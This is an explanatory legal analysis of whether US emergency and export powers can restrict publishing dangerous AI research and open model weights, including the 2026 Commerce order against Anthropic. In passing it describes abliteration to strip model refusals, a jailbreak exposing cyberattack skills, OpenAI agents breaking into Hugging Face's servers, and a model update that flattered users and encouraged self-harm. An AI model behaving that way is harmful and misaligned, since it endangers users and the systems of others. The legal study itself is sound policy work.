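# Legal limits on publishing dangerous AI research and model weights under emergency powers

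## The releases in question and the ways law can restrict them

Some of what AI developers and researchers publish could help a reader do serious harm. A downloadable model may be able to break into a company's network, and a test report may show which parts of such an attack a model can carry out. Even a paper on making models safer can describe the dangerous knowledge that its method removes. Governments have begun to use emergency and export powers against AI models they consider dangerous, and legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed further powers. A company, testing organisation or university group therefore needs to know whether it may publish such material and what could happen to it if it does.

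Much depends on what the publisher posts, because a publisher can take back some releases and not others.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A language model predicts the next word by converting text into numbers and multiplying them by billions of values learned in training, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Most developers of these models withhold the training data and the software that produced the weights, though people often call the models "open source" (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

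The usual alternative is a hosted model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can filter requests, ban users, and repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted GPT-4o model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI posted the same year. By the paper's count, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release.

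On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download it and run it on its own hardware, according to the legal publication Lawfare. No official could have had GLM-5.2 switched off for every user, because businesses could run their own copies.

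Takedowns by hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face still put a significant barrier in front of casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who has saved or reposted a copy can keep using it. Users who have the weights can also remove built-in safeguards. They can alter a model until it stops refusing requests, a process called abliteration, and a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" returns more than 8,000 models, as reported in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

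An order issued after an upload can bind the publisher and the hosting site, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. Officials who want to prevent the harm therefore have to act before publication, but courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are laws or orders that stop publication in advance.

A release can be irreversible without being dangerous. One common measure of danger is marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Small additions can accumulate over successive releases, so low marginal risk does not prove that a release is safe. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open models need so much computing power that misuse is most likely to come from well-resourced attackers. Open weights can help defenders too. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke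 into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that openness seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

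### Three sample releases

Three invented releases make it possible to compare one law with another.

**Release A.** A company posts the weights of a model with strong cyberattack skills. The standard for "strong" has changed quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

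Open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If that lag holds, open-weight models would match the skills of the OpenAI models during 2027. However, AISI cautioned that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

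Some developers already weaken their models before posting them. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The weakened model still beat its predecessor. A company in the position of release A can therefore reduce the skill that worries officials and still have a model they want to restrict.

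**Release B.** An independent evaluator publishes success rates and some of the tasks from a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, here mainly in areas such as cyberattack or weapons development. AISI's July comparison used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require a decade of security experience, with five attempts at each. It also used a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

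An attacker can learn little from a success rate on such a test beyond a hint about which model to choose. An attacker can learn more from a task, which may spell out the steps of an attack. Evaluators make this distinction themselves. The testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the flaws only in general terms because some might still be open to attack.

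**Release C.** A university group publishes a method, with code, for removing dangerous knowledge from models. The two main methods are filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the material, and "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses what the model already knows. Filtering has the better record so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can resist hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may reduce useful skills. Attackers can often bring back what unlearning suppressed. The evidence on filtering is still uneven. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which it sharply reduced knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and another in which it failed on gpt-oss.

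Release C has a plainly protective purpose and looks like the safest of the three. To remove dangerous knowledge from a model, however, a group must first specify that knowledge, often as a list of topics or a collection of documents, and then try to restore it to show that the removal holds. In the simplest unlearning code, changing one sign makes the program train the model on that knowledge instead of suppressing it. A badly drafted law could therefore treat the code as a tool for building a dangerous model.

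### Where a restriction can come from

Officials could look first to emergency statutes already in force. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, surveyed the American ones in a 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Its more promising candidates included the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards national defence; the export regulations; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the main statute for economic orders in a declared emergency. A May 2026 article in Lawfare covered the narrower question of whether the president could require companies to submit models for vetting, and dismissed IEEPA fairly quickly. So how useful a statute looks depends on what officials want to do with it. Export controls are a special case, because officials can apply them urgently without declaring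 an emergency.

A second source is new AI legislation with an emergency trigger. Such a law lets officials halt or restrict a model once they make a finding of grave risk. How well it protects publishers depends on the details of the trigger. Under a proposal from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials presented new evidence.

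Publishers may respond to a proposed law before it becomes binding. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, after China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of certain AI hacking tools, several Chinese developers released models with weaker cyberattack skills and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest full model. The timing suggests that the developers were being cautious about the proposed law, but it does not prove this, because Moonshot announced its filtered model about a week after the proposal, far too soon to have retrained a model of that size in response.

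Finally, prosecutors can use ordinary criminal law. The wording of offences such as hacking, or helping someone else to hack, is the same in an emergency as at any other time, but an emergency affects how prosecutors choose their cases and perhaps how juries hear them.

### The forms a restriction can take

An advance ban stops a release before it happens. It might be a licence requirement, under which nobody may post a covered model until a regulator approves it, or a secrecy rule for research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat licensing of model releases and classification of research findings, the latter modelled on US nuclear secrecy law. Release A would fall under the licensing rule. Releases B and C would be more likely to fall under the secrecy rule.

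A dissemination offence punishes publication after it happens. The publisher commits the crime by spreading specified information, whether or not anyone uses it, so liability depends on how the statute describes that information. A statute covering "instructions for attacking a computer network" might apply to the test tasks in release B but not to the weights in release A, which contain no human-readable instructions.

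Liability for aiding depends on someone else's wrongdoing. If an attacker uses the model from release A to shut down a hospital's computers, the court must decide whether the company aided the attack, in the legal sense, by posting the weights. Some proposed AI offences instead cover facilitation, which means making something easier for others to do. Facilitation can include help too remote or general to count as aiding.

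The last form is an order to a named company. Officials can issue one quickly. According to the Atlantic Council analysis, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with one in June 2026. Such an order suits a hosted model because the developer can obey it. It works fully against release A only if it arrives before the upload, and officials can't send one to a small university group they haven't heard of.

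### What the other side must prove

Most serious offences have a mental element, the state of mind that turns an act into a crime. For example, a man might lend his neighbour a ladder, which the neighbour then uses to burgle a house. If the lender wanted the burglary to happen, he acted with intention. If he did not care whether it happened but the neighbour had told him the plan, he acted with knowledge. If he only suspected the plan and lent the ladder anyway, he may have been reckless. If he thought the neighbour was cleaning gutters, he has done nothing wrong.

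This scheme is hard to apply to publishing to the whole world. The company in release A has no particular criminal in mind and knows only that some of its very many downloaders will probably attack somebody. An offence that requires intention will seldom cover this, but one that requires recklessness might. Careful testing complicates matters further, because the results are good evidence of care, but a prosecutor could also use them as evidence that the developer knew what its model could do. Before posting gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how much damage a malicious user could do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the exercise.

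The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If there is no record of payment, for example, a driver who contests a parking ticket loses only if she has to prove that she paid. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must generally prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but a statute can require the defendant to prove a particular defence, such as a legitimate research purpose. For release C, that choice could matter more than the definition of the offence. A licensing scheme places a greater burden on the developer, who must demonstrate safety before publishing anything.

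A publisher, or a lawyer advising one, can take the questions in this order:

1. Find the power: which statute, bill or existing offence could officials rely on, and has its trigger occurred?
2. Read what it forbids: which acts, with what mental element, and who must prove it?
3. Test it against the law of free expression, which means the First Amendment in the United States and, in the United Kingdom, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.
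4. Challenge the order or the charge, or, if the law is still a draft, write a narrower one.

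## Checking whether existing US emergency powers cover the release

Four existing US statutes might let an official stop a release quickly. The newest dates from 1977, so the official would have to apply language written for bank accounts, steel and telegraph lines to model weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) comes closest to covering a release, but it exempts much of what a publisher does from the president's power.

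| Statute | Trigger | What the president may order, and against whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | A presidential declaration, sent to Congress and published | Nothing by itself; it activates powers in other statutes | None |
| IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or substantially from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction: block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Civil: $250,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years |
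| Defense Production Act (1950) | A presidential judgement that the order promotes national defence; no declared emergency | Businesses: put government contracts first; allocate materials, services and facilities | $10,000 and one year |
| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | For wire networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also a disaster or other national emergency | Owners of communications facilities: close them or hand over control | $1,000 and one year, or $5,000 for a company; $20,000 and 20 years for intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation |

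### Three statutes that fit badly

The National Emergencies Act lets the president activate emergency powers in other statutes, which the declaration must name. A publisher who receives an emergency order should therefore first check that the declaration names the statute the order relies on. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end the emergency sooner only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

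Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things made and delivered, so the Act is better suited to obtaining a model than to suppressing one. Lawfare recounts that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. An official who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on the power to allocate materials. But the president may control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. It would be hard to argue that weights are scarce, since anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit such control to one year, with a single extension of up to 180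 days.

The Act has been more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and who held the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials could use a similar order to learn that release A was coming, but not to stop it.

The Act may also no longer be in force. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, and the House bill would extend them by five years. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would extend several other expiring laws, but only to December 11, 2026. Anyone who receives an order under the Act should first check whether the powers behind it have expired. When the powers lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that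 agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones.

Section 706 lets the president close a "facility or station for wire communication", which plausibly includes the cables and servers of the internet, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The president can use the section's radio power in a wider range of circumstances, and it might extend to mobile networks. Both powers apply to equipment rather than specific content, so an official who used section 706 against a hosting site would also shut down everything else on it.

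### What IEEPA requires before an order

IEEPA gives the president wide control over economic dealings with foreigners, on two conditions. The first is that the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and the president must declare an emergency about it. Each new threat needs a new declaration. If an American company posts release A, the model is a domestic product, so officials would have to point to the foreign attackers who might download it as the threat.

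Officials might not need a new emergency declaration to act against the release. Presidents have already declared emergencies over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and over foreign adversaries' technology in 2019. The 2019 order is a poor fit because, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, its drafters were concerned with imports, and agencies must identify particular countries or persons as adversaries. The 2015 order fits the danger better, but it mainly lets officials freeze the property of people involved in attacks. A new declaration would solve the problem, and courts seldom question emergency declarations. In the tariff litigation, the government argued that courts have no power to question them.

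The second condition requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property. A company that posts its own weights can argue that it alone owns them. The government would answer that every foreign user who downloads a copy acquires an interest in it, and Treasury, which administers most IEEPA sanctions, has long defined "interest" very broadly. Foreign users can download a public upload as easily as Americans can, so this condition probably would not protect release A for long.

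Publishers gained one argument in November 2024, when a federal appeals court decided *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Treasury had used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, software that obscures the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The court held that the software's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. Weights that thousands of strangers have copied look somewhat similar, but the developer has complete control of the weights before the upload and usually still claims rights under a licence afterwards.

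A publisher would take even a legally doubtful IEEPA order seriously because of the penalties. IEEPA makes it unlawful to violate an order, to attempt or conspire to violate one, or to cause a violation, which could make a hosting site liable too. Officials can impose a civil penalty without proving any particular state of mind. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The government has ten years to bring either kind of case.

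### The informational-materials exemption

Congress limited these powers in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, after officials had seized magazines and books arriving from embargoed countries and Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for informational materials from Cuba. Congress widened the limit in 1994. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Presidential Authorities*, denies the president authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The limit applies whether or not the exchange is commercial, and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The text gives examples ranging from publications and films to CD-ROMs and news wire feeds, but the words "including but not limited to" mean the list is not exhaustive.

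The 1994 changes matter for AI because they added the word "information" by itself, along with the phrase about format. The earlier version covered a list of items and "other informational materials", so a lawyer could argue that it protected only things resembling books and films.

The exemption has two exceptions, and both apply only to exports. One covers material whose disclosure the Espionage Act prohibits, broadly secrets about national defence. The other covers material "otherwise controlled for export" under two sections of the old export statute, though one of those sections counts only where its controls served nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. The exemption therefore protects an American who downloads weights from a Chinese developer more strongly than an American developer whose weights go abroad.

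The export exception made sense when Congress wrote it, but the statute behind it, the Export Administration Act of 1979, was temporary and lapsed in August 1994. President Clinton responded by declaring foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology a national emergency, and used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force. In 1996 he moved commercial encryption software from the State Department's munitions list to those regulations. For several years, a programmer who posted encryption code online without a licence therefore risked breaking a rule that rested on IEEPA. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules as a restriction on speech. Apart from a short revival of the old statute in 2000 and 2001, IEEPA was the legal basis for the export regulations until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

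Presidents used IEEPA for years to restrict the publication of software, which gives the government a useful precedent. That precedent is weaker now because the 2018 legislation repealed both of the sections that the export exception cites, and the exemption still refers to them. A publisher could argue that officials can no longer control anything under a repealed section, so only the Espionage Act exception survives. The government could reply that Congress replaced the old controls with new ones and cannot have meant to discard the exception. It is hard to predict which reading a court would prefer, because the publisher's fits the wording better but the government's produces a more sensible result.

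### How courts applied the exemption to TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would prohibit, which for TikTok included distributing the app through app stores, hosting it, and carrying its traffic. An official who wanted to keep weights offline might issue a similar order to GitHub, Hugging Face and the cloud companies.

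On September 27, 2020, hours before the app-store ban was due to begin, Judge Carl Nichols found in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* that users' videos, photographs and news were informational materials, and that cutting off the businesses behind the app would at least indirectly regulate them. He rejected the government's argument that it was regulating only deals between businesses, not what users shared. He also rejected its attempt to use the Espionage Act exception, since TikTok users were not plausibly sharing defence secrets. Nichols saw some force in the government's warning that such a reading would leave foreign powers free to dominate American data services, but he found no support for that argument in the statute.

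A month later, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked all the TikTok prohibitions in a suit brought by three of the app's users. She reasoned that it did not matter that the prohibitions "nominally" governed business deals, because their effect would be to stop Americans from exchanging material on the app (quoted in ASIL Insights, 2021).

Nichols used a different test when he extended his own injunction in December. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), he looked at the documents officials had relied on to determine what they were trying to control. A restriction aimed at information is unlawful even if it works through a bank or a web host, but one aimed at something else may be lawful even if it happens to burden information. For example, he explained, the government might be able to close the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs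 with its deliveries, but it could not use IEEPA to close the paper in order to stop the news, even by forbidding ink suppliers to deal with it. Commerce named Chinese propaganda and the flow of users' data as targets in its memorandum, so the prohibitions failed the test.

The difference between the two tests could decide a case about weights. Suppose officials, citing sanctions evasion, order a cloud company to stop serving a developer, which takes the developer's models off the internet. Under Beetlestone's test the developer has a strong claim, because the order has the effect of stopping an exchange of information. Under Nichols's test the developer must show from the officials' own papers that the models were a target. Careful drafting helps the government under his test, unless officials repeatedly wrote in those papers that they were worried about who might download the weights.

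In the suit brought by WeChat users, Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco halted the ban on different grounds, finding that it raised serious First Amendment questions, particularly for Chinese-speaking Americans with no real substitute for the app. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020) noted how far the arguments in the TikTok and WeChat suits had diverged. A publisher should plead both the exemption and the First Amendment. Judges often consider the statutory argument first because it lets them avoid a constitutional ruling.

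All three judges ruled at a preliminary stage. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 and the government dropped its appeals, so no appeals court decided whether the judges were right.

### What the tariff ruling adds

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that the statute lists nine things a president may do, that taxing is not among them, and that "regulate" does not ordinarily include it. It also noted that no president had found such a power in IEEPA before.

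Chief Justice Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Under that doctrine, a president who claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, observing that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine.

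The tariff ruling gives publishers limited help against a ban on sending weights abroad, because IEEPA's text includes the words "prohibit" and "exportation" and so provides the textual basis that the tariffs lacked. IEEPA also supported the export regulations for years. The ruling would help publishers more against an unusual order, such as one that relied on IEEPA alone to create a general licensing system for AI models. Even then, its help would be limited, because only three justices have applied the major questions doctrine to this statute and the Court declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

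### Are weights informational materials?

The TikTok judges did not have to decide what counts as informational material, because the government accepted that videos and photographs do. For model weights, that question could decide the case. An order forbidding an upload would regulate the weights directly, so the publisher would win if the weights counted as informational material and neither exception applied.

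A publisher can argue from the text that the exemption for informational materials covers model weights, since "any information", "regardless of format", naturally includes a file of numbers. Congress also named CD-ROMs in 1994, when they commonly carried software. The exception for export-controlled material supports the same reading, because Congress would hardly have needed it if the exemption had never covered technical material. Litigants have begun to use the argument. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in June 2026 over the order that had cut off its access to Anthropic's model. It claimed, among other things, that the order exceeded IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The Harvard Law Review essay says it is arguable that the model and its outputs are informational materials.

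The government would argue that weights function more like a machine than a manual. People read, watch or listen to almost everything on the statutory list, but almost nobody reads weights. People load them into a computer, which then performs tasks that could include breaking into a hospital's network. The tariff ruling offers some support for this argument, because the justices interpreted "regulate" partly by the words around it, and a court could interpret "information" in the same way.

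Treasury's regulations also favour the government. Its Iran rules exclude from the exemption any software subject to the export regulations and any work "not fully created and in existence" at the time of a deal. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court relied on the rule about unfinished works when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had dealt with Iranian companies over software for planning chemical production. The case is probably the closest appellate precedent for weights, but the court deferred to Treasury's interpretation, which the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop doing. Nichols also later found that the rule about unfinished works went further than the statute allows.

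On balance, the publisher has the better argument for finished weights that anyone may download for free, because the exemption is worded very broadly and Congress broadened it on purpose. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, whose answers do not yet exist when the customer signs up. It is also weaker for a model customised for one foreign client, as *Amirnazmi* suggests. A judge who had just read evidence of a working cyberattack might still find the comparison with a machine persuasive.

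### Applying the exemption to the three releases

For release A, IEEPA is a usable but risky basis for an order. Officials could declare an emergency about foreign cyberattacks, forbid the company to export the weights, and rely on the penalties to deter it until the courts decided the case. The company would have a good chance of winning on the exemption. If a foreign company posted the weights, officials could freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to pay it. They would have more trouble stopping Americans from downloading a free copy, because a download is an import of information and neither exception applies.

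Release B is much safer because success rates and a written report are clearly publications, as are the test tasks if they consist of text. Tasks that include working attack code raise the same argument about function as weights do, though a reader can at least study the code. The main risk is the Espionage Act exception. An evaluator who built weapons tests with help from a government laboratory should check the tasks for defence secrets before publishing.

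The exemption covers the paper in release C, and probably also covers finished code that the group posts for everyone. It is less certain to cover the group's dealings before publication. If the group develops the code jointly with researchers at a sanctioned foreign institution, Treasury may treat the collaboration as a service that helps create a new work, which its rules place outside the exemption. The group could then face a penalty for the collaboration even if publishing the code is lawful.

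## Checking US export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Commerce Department officials can restrict an export without declaring an emergency, and IEEPA's informational-materials exemption does not bind them when they use export law. A publisher has to rely on the published exclusion, under which the export regulations do not cover most technology and software that is already public. In June 2026 Commerce applied those regulations to AI models for the first time. The episode shows how fast officials can act, but the models were hosted, so it does not settle how the exclusion would work for an open-weight release.

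### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to determine whether an item is subject to those regulations, and then whether they require a licence for it.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, the export regulations cover every item in the United States and every American item elsewhere, unless an exclusion applies. Far fewer items need a licence. BIS gives each sensitive item a classification number on its Commerce Control List, and whether an export needs a licence usually depends on that number, the destination and the user. Exporters can send unlisted items to most customers without one. A company's unpublished weights can therefore be subject to the regulations for months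 without anyone needing a licence to send them abroad, though officials can add a requirement.

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but a Canadian engineer on a work visa is. If BIS controlled a company's model weights as technology, the company might need a licence before that engineer could open the file in its San Francisco office.

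BIS usually adds a licence requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also impose one by writing privately to a company, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a public rule has often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

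Under the regulation that Commerce used in June 2026, BIS can impose the requirement only on an item that is already subject to the regulations. This limit matters for publishers because the letter cannot impose the requirement on an item that an exclusion covers.

### What the exclusions cover

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology or software from the controls when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include open libraries, conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". An author can also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted.

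The phrase about further dissemination could mean that some open-weight releases don't legally count as published. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 avoids this problem because it lets anyone pass on copies. A developer that approves each downloader or forbids reposting may not have legally published its weights, even if it distributed them very widely. A licence that only forbids harmful uses probably avoids the problem too, because it restricts how people use the weights, not whether they can share them.

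Another exclusion can protect work before publication. It covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. If the researchers let the sponsor block publication for other reasons, they lose the exclusion until the sponsor no longer has that power. They also lose it for any results they decide to keep restricted.

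BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion for published material. The first is encryption software, which stays controlled even after publication unless its source code is public and meets additional requirements. For this software alone, the regulations define "export" to include making it available on a website that people abroad can reach, unless the developer takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. A printed book containing the same code is not subject to the regulations. The second exception covers code that is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. Neither exception mentions model weights.

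### The 2025 rule on weights

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it created entry 4E091 for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced with controlled American chips, including versions fine-tuned later.

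BIS did not apply the entry to open weights, exempting any model that was "published" as defined in section 734.7(a). *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts this exemption among the provisions that made the rule "largely symbolic". In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives a practical reason for leaving open models out: nobody can contain them once they are public.

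Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS had still not removed the rule in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, although many later accounts describe it as rescinded. The regulations as of August 17, 2026 still contained the provision on foreign-made weights. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

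In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

A developer who sends unpublished weights above the threshold to a foreign partner is therefore relying on an announcement that BIS could reverse. Posting the weights publicly does not depend on that announcement, because the rule exempts published models.

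### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show officials their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. The disclaimer prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power, but it does not change the powers that Congress had already given the Commerce Department, so it does not guarantee that developers can publish without permission.

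Commerce used those powers ten days later, on June 12, when Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models. Mythos 5 had strong cyberattack skills, and Fable 5 was a version that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Lutnick required an individual licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

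Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, deals with an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain how either model might help those users.

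In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government acted because officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. The company still complied, and it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

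Commerce eased the order in two steps. On June 26 it allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that neither model needed a licence any longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

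According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed, as conditions of the withdrawal, to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic therefore continued to restrict Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended, under terms it had negotiated in private. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion LegalTech, the customer that had sued over the order, then dropped its case. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

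### The dispute over the order

The government's defenders say that the danger was serious and the company uncooperative. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that gave access to something like a working cyber weapon. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the government assesses such risks itself. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

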